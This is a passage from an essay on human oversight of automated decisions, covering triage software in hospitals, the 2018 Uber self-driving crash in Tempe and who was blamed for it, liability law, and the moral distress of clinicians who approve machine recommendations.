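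The participant's values could change where the agent assigned a patient. The agent started with 1 to 3 points for the severity of the patient's symptoms, then added or subtracted up to one point for fitness, age, sex, profession and marital status. A score of 3 led to intensive care, 2 to the ward, and anything lower to treatment at home. Van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of a single 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness. If the participant preferred to save older people, women, married people and healthcare workers, the librarian scored 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and went home. With those four preferences reversed, the same formula would give him 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 and a ward bed for the same illness.

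Yet participants' stated values didn't predict their own decisions. They may not have held strong views about marital status or profession, or a few yes-or-no questions may have been a bad way to measure those views. Either is a problem for anyone who wants to replace a doctor's case-by-case judgement with preferences recorded in advance.

### What human discretion adds and what it costs

A human helps most with factual errors by supplying information that the software doesn't have. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* points out that pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, overestimate it in people with darker skin. A nurse who sees such a patient struggling to breathe can distrust a reassuring reading. The paper also notes that software trained mostly on men's heart attacks can miss fatigue, nausea and jaw pain, which women often report. A nurse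 who knows this can order a heart trace despite a low priority score.

Some hospitals might therefore do better to ask nurses what they can see that isn't on the screen, rather than whether they agree with the triage category. The answers would also help designers decide what information to collect next.

When triage involves a value judgement, a human can notice that a rule doesn't suit the case. For instance, the patient at the top of the list may not want a ventilator, or two patients with the same score may be a mother and her newborn. Yüksel Elgin and Elgin (2024), in *Ethical implications of AI-driven clinical decision support systems on healthcare resource allocation*, use Rosalind McDougall's term "value flexibility" for the ability to move between an algorithm's recommendations and human values. The 23 healthcare professionals they interviewed in Turkey thought software could allocate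 resources more efficiently but worried that it would worsen inequalities and neglect individual patients.

Flexibility can make triage inconsistent. The physicians Laxar and colleagues studied all worked in one department, but described different criteria for triage. Some mentioned checklists and frailty scores, while others stressed experience that no checklist could capture. If one physician gives priority to the patient most likely to survive and the next to the patient in most urgent need, whether someone gets a bed depends partly on who is on duty, an element of chance that nobody agreed to and patients don't know about. Written rules can differ too, as American states' ventilator guidelines would rank the same patient differently, but with a written rule, patients in one hospital can at least know what standard applies to them.

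Clinicians' discretion can also be biased. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* cites an analysis of 3.5 million emergency visits in which Black patients received less follow-up than white patients with identical oxygen readings. The readings were already more likely to miss low oxygen in Black patients, so the clinicians made the device's error worse. A rule that only required a human to check the reading could have increased the harm here.

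Software may reduce some of this variation. Nurses interviewed in China for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* thought that it narrowed the gap between experienced and inexperienced staff and limited the effects of tiredness, though these were impressions rather than measurements. Software can also repeat the same bias in every hospital that uses it, although testers can look for that bias by changing only a patient's sex or race. They can't run this test on a nurse's decisions during a busy shift, but a hospital can check whether its nurses move some groups up the queue more often than others with similar symptoms.

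These differences favour giving clinicians more freedom to overrule factual judgements than value judgements. A nurse who sees that a patient is grey and sweating should be able to raise the patient's priority at once, because a delay could be fatal and a doctor can soon check the nurse's judgement. A doctor who wants to depart from the hospital's rule for allocating ventilators should normally have to give a reason and persuade a colleague or a triage committee. That takes time, but there is usually more time for this decision than for one in the waiting room, and the doctor's reason may show that the rule needs changing.

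## Who is blamed and who is liable when a human was in the loop

A nurse who accepts the software's triage category, or a doctor who overrules it, may later be blamed for a patient's death, charged with a crime or asked to pay compensation. These consequences don't always fall on the same person or company. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its safety operator pleaded guilty to a crime. Uber, which had developed the software and employed the operator, settled with the victim's family and never faced criminal charges.

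### What the car detected

On the evening of 18 March, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental software was approaching at about 44 mph. Its only occupant, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software and take over in an emergency. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

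The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the collision. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Response |
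|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, either standing still or moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, at first standing still, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The car plans to steer around it |
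| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | The car recognises an emergency but holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | The car sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The software had more than five seconds of data on Herzberg steadily crossing the road, but it couldn't use the data because each time it reclassified her, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

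Uber deliberately delayed braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software waited one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. It gave the operator no alert during that second, even though the design relied on her to respond to the emergency. If the danger was still there afterwards, the car braked hard only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking might have made the crash less severe.

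### What Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own factory-installed collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both features switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo had technical reasons for this, since their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo stopped short of it or slowed considerably.

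Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two operators, one to watch the road and another to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB thought the second operator had been a safeguard, both as another pair of eyes and as a reminder to the first to pay attention.

The cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on using phones, and dismissed nine of them. The company therefore knew that operators were looking at phones, but it had no dedicated safety manager and no adequate plan for keeping them attentive.

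### What the operator could have done

Vasquez had supervised the car on this route 73 times. On the night of the crash, while the car was moving on public roads, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. One of these glances lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from Herzberg, who was in clear view under the streetlights. The NTSB calculated that an operator who braked as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time. In the experiments Zhang and colleagues combined, urgent takeovers took 2.25 seconds on average, which would have been slightly too slow to stop in time.

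The NTSB's limit looks cautious. It seems to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, but a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in that time at a constant speed. On the NTSB's figures for speed and braking, the car needed about 70 feet to stop. That left the operator 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds at 44 mph, in which to react, so an operator with an average reaction time could have narrowly avoided hitting Herzberg.

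The NTSB and Vasquez's lawyers disagree about what she was looking at. The NTSB concluded that it was her personal phone, and records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In *Demand For Dismissal*, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), told prosecutors that she was only listening to the show, which Uber allowed, and that her personal phone was on the passenger seat. They said the phone near her knee was her work phone, on which Uber required her to follow a stream of messages. According to them, the phones' different-coloured cases made this obvious in the video.

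This account doesn't match what Vasquez first told the NTSB. She said that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet recorded no such use. Prosecutors replied to her lawyers that she could present her version at trial, but the case never went to trial. If the lawyers were right, Uber had given her a reason to look away from the road, and more of the fault for her distraction belongs to the company.

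### The charge, the plea and the settlement

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause" of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Tests found methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood, which may have affected her judgement. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. But a newspaper reader could easily take "probable cause" to mean that Vasquez was mainly to blame.

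The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. The attorney there, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The letter gave no reasons. Polk recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and returned the case to the first office. Police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019).

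In August 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the hearing Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer said Uber should share the blame for leaving her without a second operator.

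The grand jury could indict her for negligent homicide only if it found probable cause that she had departed grossly from the care a reasonable person would take in her situation. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Kratter and Morrison complained that prosecutors had let the jurors compare her with the driver of an ordinary car instead of someone monitoring an automated car. The second comparison might not have helped her, because watching the road was almost all of her job and Uber had trained her for three weeks to do it. But people are bad at watching a machine that hardly ever fails, so a reasonable monitor's attention might also have wandered, though looking at a screen for 26 seconds is harder to excuse.

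Uber settled with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash. Kratter and Morrison, who were arguing one side of the case, alleged that Uber did so to keep damaging evidence out of court, and that it steered the police investigation towards Vasquez. The settlement shows that a family can receive compensation before anyone establishes who was at fault.

### Real fault and shifted blame

Vasquez was at fault if the NTSB's account is right. She knew that operators weren't allowed to use phones, had the training and the time to react, and repeatedly looked away from the road. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked an instrument that would have shown them the danger, but she could have seen it by watching the road.

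Uber's managers were also at fault. The NTSB called Vasquez's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and Uber could have anticipated it. The company removed other safeguards and relied on the operator's attention, the one most likely to fail. It is hard to see why the only criminal penalty should fall on the person with the least power over how the tests were designed.

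This unequal treatment fits Elish's account of the moral crumple zone, but it doesn't prove that blaming Vasquez helped Uber. Polk had cleared the company of criminal liability 17 months before the grand jury indicted Vasquez. Criminal law also makes it easier to prosecute one person for one act than a company for many decisions, whether or not anyone wants a scapegoat.

A better comparison is with the same car driving with no one inside. Herzberg would still have died, and the public could have blamed only Uber and Arizona's officials. But Uber could hardly have defended sending out an empty car that was slow to brake in emergencies. The NTSB called the operator the "primary countermeasure". Her presence seems to have made a dangerous design look acceptable, as Green warns, and she took the blame when it failed.

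Uber made safety changes even though the operator was blamed. When it resumed testing in December 2018, its cars carried two operators, monitored their attention in real time and kept Volvo's automatic braking system enabled. Uber had also removed the one-second delay. In the company's own simulation, its newer software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. However, Uber was under unusual pressure, since the crash had made news worldwide and Arizona's governor had suspended its testing there.

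### Whom people blame when both make mistakes

Researchers can test whether people blame the human too readily by changing who made the mistake and keeping everything else the same. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes one such experiment, which Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They asked almost 5,000 people about imaginary crashes in which a car under shared control killed a pedestrian.

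Each car had a primary driver, who did most of the driving, and a secondary driver, who was there to step in. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the secondary driver wrongly took control and caused the crash, and participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In others, the primary driver headed towards a pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to brake, so both made a mistake. When one was a human and the other a machine, participants blamed the human more, in either role.

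The second kind of story closely resembles the Tempe crash, where both the car and the operator failed to brake. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers, and suggested that regulators might need to set safety standards. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because jurors hear days of testimony about what a company knew, while the study's participants read a short story that gave no history for either driver.

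A later study, *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), found no such bias. People blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. Meier and colleagues suggest that people hold machines to human standards when they see them as autonomous. Participants in the earlier study may not have seen a car as autonomous, or attitudes may have changed since.

In one of their experiments, Meier and colleagues also found that the more people blamed the human, the less they blamed the machine. Harm shifting requires this pattern. But both the human and the machine were involved in the incident, whereas a company's managers are usually not at the scene of a crash.

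People may blame a driver even when they know the task was too hard. In an experiment by researchers at Delft, participants mainly blamed the drivers of partly automated cars for crashes, although they recognised that automation had made the drivers less able to avoid them. The researchers call this a "culpability gap", according to TU Delft's AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control, published in *AI and Ethics*. A fair account of the driver's limits, such as a lawyer might give in court, may therefore not change public opinion.

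### Whom people blame for a death in triage

Two online experiments from 2026 examined similar questions in a hospital setting. Participants in *In the loop, out of sync* read about triage software that misclassified a patient, who died a preventable death. They rated the responsibility of the software, a nurse, the hospital IT staff who had designed the system, and the hospital board that had commissioned it.

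In the first experiment, 260 people read one of three versions, in which the software needed the nurse's approval (in the loop), the nurse only monitored it (on the loop), or the nurse was out of the loop. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two versions. Both ratings differed from the out-of-the-loop rating by more than 1.39 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, an average rating in the higher group would exceed about 92% of the ratings in the lower one.

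The difference between approving and monitoring matters a great deal to lawyers, but these participants seem to have thought that the nurse's ability to intervene was enough to blame the nurse. Changing nurses from approvers to monitors may therefore not protect them from public blame.

Ratings of the IT staff and the board also differed by more than 0.73 standard deviations between the versions with a nurse in or on the loop and the version without one. The abstract gives the size of this difference but not its direction, so it doesn't show whether blame shifted. The nurse's presence may have taken blame off the board, or it may have increased blame for everyone, perhaps because the death then looked easier to prevent.

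The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. This changed people's ratings of how responsible the IT staff and the board were, but their ratings of the nurse barely changed. The abstract describes this as design failures shifting blame "higher up the decision-making chain". But if people blame the nurse as much as before, the blame on managers is additional.

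The quality of the design also had modest effects on how people judged managers, accounting for roughly 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board, after allowing for the other factors. People judged the nurse about as harshly for failing to correct a badly designed system as for failing to correct a good one, though a bad design can make the error much harder to catch.

### How the law treats drivers

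Courts can correct such judgements, but some branches of law do so more than others. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed an offence, and it can convict a driver without considering what the manufacturer should have done. In December 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. According to NHPR, this was apparently the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system.

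A civil jury can hold a manufacturer partly liable for a crash even when the driver was distracted and bears most of the fault. In 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for a phone he had dropped, and his car hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman standing beside it and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

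Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, protects some drivers from prosecution. Under the Act, a "user-in-charge" is a person who sits at the controls while an authorised self-driving feature is in use. If the car speeds or hits someone while it is driving itself, the user-in-charge generally commits no driving offence. A company known as the authorised self-driving entity answers to regulators for how the car drives. The user still has other duties, such as having insurance, and loses the immunity if they fail to take over in the time allowed after the car signals them to. How fair this is depends on how long the warning is, since a distracted driver may need seven to ten seconds.

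The immunity would not have helped Vasquez, because her job was to monitor the car, and regulators can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Drivers of Level 2 cars aren't covered either, because they must also monitor the car. The Act prevents unfair blame by removing the driver's duty to watch the road, so it doesn't protect people who still have that duty.

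Britain deals with compensation separately. Under a 2018 Act, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim is paid without anyone having to decide who was to blame, and doesn't have to prove that the software was defective or wait years for a trial. This is close to the insurance fund that Danaher suggested for tragic choices.

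### Nurses and doctors who follow or reject advice

Clinicians have no comparable immunity. In a negligence case in Britain or the United States, a court generally asks whether the clinician did what a competent colleague would have done in the same situation, and whether any failure to do so harmed the patient. The software's advice is part of that situation, so a clinician can be found negligent after following it or cleared after rejecting it.

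| | The software was right | The software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The nurse follows it** | No harm from the decision, so no claim | Liable if a competent nurse would have caught the error |
| **The nurse rejects it** | Liable if a competent nurse would have followed it | No harm from the decision, so no claim |

A nurse who approved a low priority for the man with the aching jaw would therefore be liable only if there were signs that a competent nurse would have noticed. Whether or not the nurse is liable, the hospital may have been negligent in how it chose or tested the software.

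If a patient is harmed because a nurse rejected correct advice from triage software or followed wrong advice, the nurse's liability depends on what competent nurses normally do. As long as most nurses rely on a standard triage scale, a nurse who follows the scale and rejects unusual but correct advice has a good defence, while one who follows unusual advice that turns out to be wrong is more likely to be held liable. This gives nurses a reason to follow the software only when it confirms what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of its value if it is more accurate than they are.

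The incentive could reverse once following the software becomes normal practice. A nurse who wrongly overrode it would then have the hardest decision to justify, so nurses might accept a triage category they doubt because it is legally safer. Fear of liability would add to automation bias. A court could limit both problems by considering what the nurse could see and had time to check, regardless of what most colleagues do, but nurses can't know in advance that a court will take this approach.

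Nurses seldom pay the compensation themselves. If an employed nurse is negligent at work, the hospital is normally liable, and its insurer or a public scheme pays. The hospital can still discipline the nurse, and a professional regulator can restrict or withdraw the nurse's licence. A hospital could therefore settle quickly with the man's family and then hold a disciplinary hearing against the nurse. The nurse's best defence would be a record of what was on the screen and how many other patients were waiting.

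## Moral distress and powerlessness in the person who must approve

Suppose the disciplinary hearing clears the nurse who approved a low priority for the man with the aching jaw. The hospital has paid his family and nobody blames the nurse any more, but the nurse still thinks about him on the way home. More authority might have prevented this distress if the nurse had wanted to move him up the queue and a manager had refused, but it would have made no difference if the man had shown no sign of a heart attack.

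### Knowing what is right and being unable to do it

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in 1984, drawing on encounters with student nurses, and traced it to institutional constraints. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* divides his definition into a moral judgement and an inability to act on it. A nurse who thinks a patient should see a doctor at once, but whose manager forbids overriding the triage software, meets both conditions. If the nurse can't tell whether the software is right, they haven't made the judgement, so they don't have moral distress in Jameton's sense, even if they are very upset.

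*Moral distress*, a study of staff in dementia care, explains that Jameton separated initial distress from reactive distress in 1993. Initial distress is the frustration, anger and anxiety that people feel when they meet the obstacle. Reactive distress comes from not having acted on those feelings. The nurse whose manager forbids overrides may feel initial distress while the patient is still at the desk and reactive distress that evening. A rule requiring approval could make the reactive distress worse, because the nurse put their name to a category they thought was wrong, which goes further than keeping quiet.

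Later writers have asked whether the obstacle can be inside the person. *Student nurses experiences of moral distress* lists self-doubt, lack of assertiveness and lack of understanding as possible internal constraints. Software could easily cause self-doubt in a new nurse, who may think a patient looks ill but trust the computer's assessment over their own. The nurse then doesn't press the override button, even though it works and the manager allows its use. If internal constraints count, a hospital can't show that its nurses have enough power just by giving them an override button.

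Some researchers define moral distress without requiring that people know what is right. *What is ‘moral distress’?*, a literature review, describes work by Kälvemark and colleagues, who found that health workers were also distressed when they were unsure what to do, and called this moral distress too. An approver with thirty seconds and no way to check the software probably suffers more from being unsure than from being forbidden to do what they think is right. It seems better to distinguish the two, whatever they are called, because permission to override the software helps a nurse who disagrees with it, while a nurse who is unsure needs time and information.

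Theorists also disagree about why moral distress matters. According to *The moral significance of moral distress*, Jameton saw it mainly as a sign that an institution was failing morally, whereas later theorists have concentrated on the damage to workers' well-being. Suppose a hospital trains its nurses not to worry about triage categories they can't check. Their distress falls, which is good for them, but patients are no safer and the hospital has lost a warning sign. However, the same paper notes that Jameton's view risks treating distress as unimportant when no institution caused it.

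### Regret without wrongdoing

A doctor who gives the last ventilator to one of two patients may have all the authority they want, but is still left with regret about the other patient, which only another ventilator could have prevented.

Bernard Williams described a different case, in which there is no choice to regret. A lorry driver, through no fault of their own, runs over a child who darts into the road. A bystander would be horrified, but the driver also feels that the death is something they did. Williams called this agent-regret. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article about soldiers who work with autonomous weapons, uses the example along with David Sussman's view that it would be wrong for anyone else to resent the driver, but that the driver should resist others' attempts to excuse them.

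Alexander extends the idea to an owner riding in their self-driving car when it kills a pedestrian, and expects the owner to feel responsible even though the car made the decision. This is plausible, but it is a prediction from a thought experiment, and the owner, unlike the lorry driver, wasn't steering.

An approving nurse is somewhere between them. The triage category took effect because the nurse approved it, which connects the nurse to the death in a way that working in the same department would not. Yet if nothing could have revealed the error, any nurse at that desk would have approved it. A nurse who only monitors the list has no approval to remember, but might regret doing nothing just as much.

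### Which arrangement should hurt most

These accounts lead to different predictions about four ways of making a decision. In the table, "being absent" means being out of the loop.

| Arrangement | Moral distress from constraint | Regret after a tragic choice | Agent-regret after an error nobody could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | Low, unless the institution withholds staff or equipment | High | High |
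| Deciding with advice | Low, if the person can reject the advice without penalty | Perhaps lower, because the advice supports the choice | High, especially after rejecting advice that was right |
| Approving with little real choice | High when the person sees a mistake and can't correct it | Lower, unless the person feels complicit | Hard to predict: the person took part but changed nothing |
| Being absent | None about making the decision, but possibly high for staff who must carry it out | Low for clinicians, but possibly higher for those who wrote the rule | Low |

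If the predictions are right, someone who has to approve decisions they can't change could be worse off than both someone with full control and someone who isn't there, so the burden doesn't simply fall as control falls. Danaher's case for leaving tragic choices to machines depends on the last row, where the person isn't there.

An approver's distress depends largely on whether they notice mistakes. A nurse who trusts the software completely and never learns what happened to the patients may feel none. A more skilled nurse in the same job sees which patients are in the wrong category and can't do anything about it, so a powerless role would be hardest on the most capable approvers.

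### What happens when only one option is left

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of available options affects an overseer's sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants, recruited online, watched ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone in flight. In each, a problem such as bad weather arose and an alarm handed control to the participant. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

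Some participants could choose any of the six actions. For the others, a simulated AI had greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt on a seven-point scale.

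People with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they knew less and had less to do with causing the crash. Having six options rather than two made no significant difference. People with one option also chose more accurately and faster than everyone else, but cutting the options from six to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy.

This creates a dilemma for designers of oversight. Leaving people only one option reduced mistakes and made the drone safer, but it also removed the choice that made them feel responsible. A designer who wants to prevent crashes should leave one option, but could then ask why the drone needs a person to press the button, and Faas and colleagues raise a similar question. To have someone responsible, the designer must leave a choice and accept some extra crashes, which is a lot to ask of people on the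 ground.

The experiment may exaggerate the dilemma, because the simulated AI was always right in the nine flights that counted towards accuracy. A participant who pressed the only available button without watching the video would have scored perfectly. Real software will sometimes grey out the correct action, and a person left with only the wrong option will crash.

People with more options made more mistakes in the first nine flights and so caused more crashes, which could also explain why they felt more responsible. Faas and colleagues asked about responsibility only after the last flight, so it is hard to separate the effect of having a choice from the effect of making mistakes.

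The participants who felt less responsible didn't hold the developer more responsible to make up for it. If the result carries over to hospitals, narrowing a nurse's options could reduce the nurse's sense of responsibility without anyone else taking it up. (For the AI itself the paper is unclear, reporting a difference between the groups in its results but none in its summary.)

Faas and colleagues measured responsibility, not distress, so the lower ratings don't show that participants suffered less. Jameton's theory predicts that the two can move in opposite directions. Someone may be distressed because they feel a death wasn't their decision. The experiment was unlikely to show this, since in nine out of ten flights the AI removed only wrong answers. Moral distress would require a participant to see the right action greyed out on the screen and then have to watch the crash.

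The people with several options felt more responsible than those with one even for the drone crash that nobody could prevent. Seeing choices on a screen may therefore make people feel responsible for results they can't affect. Faas and colleagues warn against giving overseers such "pseudo-choices". They would be tempting to a hospital, since nurses who had them might accept blame more readily.

### Moving the decision to a committee

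Before software could relieve clinicians of tragic choices, hospitals planned to do so with triage committees, which appear in many state guidelines. These committees might reduce distress or only pass it on to their members. Much the same question applies to software, except that committee members can describe what the work is like.

*Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations* (Butler, Webster and colleagues, 2022) describes 12 simulations in Washington State in which 41 experienced clinicians and ethicists practised triage between December 2020 and February 2021. Each team read brief, anonymous patient summaries and sorted the patients into five categories by chance of survival. The researchers watched the sessions and interviewed 21 participants.

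Participants agreed that a separate team would protect bedside clinicians. But they expected the work to distress the team, and many found it hard not to feel personally responsible for what would happen to the patients. Several doctors thought they had a professional duty to accept that responsibility.

Some features of the task made it easier. One intensive-care doctor was reassured that the team only estimated each patient's chance of survival, which doctors do all the time, and left allocating ventilators to a later step. Another was glad not to know how many beds were left. An emergency doctor said the decision was too heavy for one person and was relieved when the team agreed. These features partly divide the decision so that no one person feels they made it. That can spare people needless guilt, but it could also let a careless team feel better than it should.

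Other features made it harder. A nurse and ethicist objected that someone else had already decided which information was relevant, and that working from it felt like a violation of "our basic obligations as clinicians". A remote approver who sees only the software's inputs is in a similar position. Another doctor could accept that a patient wouldn't get a ventilator only if the doctor knew the patient would get palliative care. That doctor was distressed about what would happen after the decision, when the team had no control.

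Distress, or the wish to avoid it, may also have affected the results. Several participants said that when teams were unsure about a patient, they tended to choose the more hopeful category. This is humane, but if every doubtful patient moves up, the categories become less useful for identifying the patients most likely to benefit. As the sessions went on, the teams also became faster and discussed patients more abstractly. One participant called the later discussions "clearer, but also colder", and some worried about becoming robotic. If this happened within 90 minutes, it could happen to a nurse who approves categories all day.

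A few participants talked about leaving the decisions to a computer. One emergency doctor expected to sleep at night partly because they had wrestled with each decision, and thought this honoured the patient in a way that following an algorithm could not. Danaher's remedy would take away what makes the choice bearable for such a doctor. Another participant disliked the plan to break ties at random, which felt like abandoning the principles behind the whole process. However, these participants had volunteered for triage teams, so they may have been unusually willing to take on the burden of deciding, and none of them had tried leaving the decisions to a computer.

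The interviews suggest that at least some of the distress would move to the committee. They can't show whether total distress would fall, because Butler and colleagues didn't use a distress scale or compare the teams with bedside staff, and nobody's life depended on the answers.

A committee can also change the kind of distress that bedside clinicians feel. A doctor who chooses between two patients regrets the one they couldn't save. If a committee chooses instead, the doctor may believe it chose wrongly and still have to disconnect the patient, which is moral distress as Jameton defined it. Butler and colleagues' participants expected that carrying out the decisions would distress clinical staff. Of the 26 guidelines that Piscitello and colleagues reviewed, 22 discussed taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, but they rarely explained how to support the staff who would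 have to do it.

Replacing the committee with software would not solve that problem and might make it worse, because a doctor can't argue with software the way they can with a committee.

### What studies of nurses have measured

Three recent studies asked hospital nurses about AI. Only one of them measured moral distress.

| Study | Participants | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Clej and colleagues | 239 nurses in one Romanian hospital | Moral distress, and how likely nurses said they were to override AI alerts |
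| *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* | 162 triage nurses in nine Shanghai hospitals | Attitudes to AI triage and intention to use it |
| *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* | 18 emergency nurses in two Shanghai hospitals | Opinions, in interviews |

Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026), in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, surveyed nurses whose hospital was gradually introducing software that scored patients' risk of getting worse, reordered nurses' tasks and suggested text for their notes. They adapted an existing scale of moral distress to cover digital systems. In one item, they asked whether nurses felt pressure to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their clinical judgement, which is almost exactly the situation of a powerless approver.

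Nurses with more moral distress said they were more likely to override alerts, as did nurses with more alert fatigue, meaning that frequent alerts had made them less responsive. Average intention to override, on a scale from 8 to 40, was 9.4 among the nurses with the least alert fatigue and 18.9 among those with the most. Moral distress statistically accounted for about a third of the link between alert fatigue and intention to override. This part of the link was weaker where nurses felt psychologically safe, meaning able to question decisions or admit mistakes without fear of punishment.

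If nurses act on these intentions to override the software, their distress could harm patients as well as themselves. A nurse who is worn out by alerts and rejects them by reflex will reject good ones along with bad ones. A hospital that counted overrides as evidence of independent judgement would then include rejections caused by exhaustion. But Clej and colleagues had no records of what nurses did, and they collected all their data in a single survey. Distress may make nurses want to override the software, distrust of the software may distress them, or a badly run ward may cause both.

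The survey also can't show how much of the distress came from AI. Only a fifth of the nurses had received formal training on any of the tools, and the distress scale also covered conflicts with other constraints at work. The survey had no comparison group without the software.

The nurses in the Shanghai survey had all used AI triage for at least three months. They could accept, question or override its recommendation, and they remained responsible for the final decision. Those who felt they could question the system without being blamed had more favourable attitudes towards it. Every nurse had the same right to override, so this fits the idea that feeling able to use that right matters more than formally having it. But a nurse could like the software because it saves time and still be distressed about a patient it misjudged.

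In the interviews, nurses hoped that AI would take some pressure off them. Ten of the 18 had used it. They could change the category it assigned when they disagreed, but there were no clear rules about when they should. One nurse asked who would be responsible if a patient got worse because staff had followed the system's prompts. Another said a series of pop-up windows took so long to deal with that five or six more patients were queuing by the end. These nurses seem to have had more trouble with uncertainty and workload than with being prevented from doing what they thought was right.

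None of the three studies compared nurses' distress with and without an AI in the decision. The nearest comparison is van den Bosch and colleagues' simulated pandemic, in which people without medical training felt less moral strain when an AI agent decided everything. That is weak evidence about nurses who will see the patient again in an hour. It is still uncertain whether requiring nurses to approve a machine's decisions distresses them more than letting them decide alone or leaving them out of the decision.

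To test whether the software reduces moral distress or shifts it, a hospital group could introduce it in some departments before others and survey all the nurses several times. The survey would need separate questions about whether something stopped nurses from doing what they thought right, whether they were unsure, and whether they felt responsible for what happened, because a single distress score could stay level while one burden replaced another. The researchers should also survey the people who carry out the decisions and those who set the software's thresholds. Otherwise, they might record a fall in distress when it had shifted from the nurses to these other people.

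### Analogies from war and the railways

Military researchers have a similar debate about operators of autonomous weapons. The analogy is loose because soldiers, unlike nurses, mean to kill, but in both cases a person shares a fatal decision with a machine. Some writers expect autonomous weapons to reduce moral injury, since fewer soldiers would have to kill anyone. Alexander argues that operators may instead become morally "enmeshed" with the machine and feel that its acts are their own.

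Alexander compares the operator with a commander, who bears the burden of what their troops do even when the troops act on their own. The comparison is persuasive, but it fits a hospital director who chose the software better than a nurse who had no say. Alexander also relies on reports that bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots and sometimes mourned them when they were destroyed. Those reports show that the teams were attached to the robots, not that anyone felt responsible for what the robots did.

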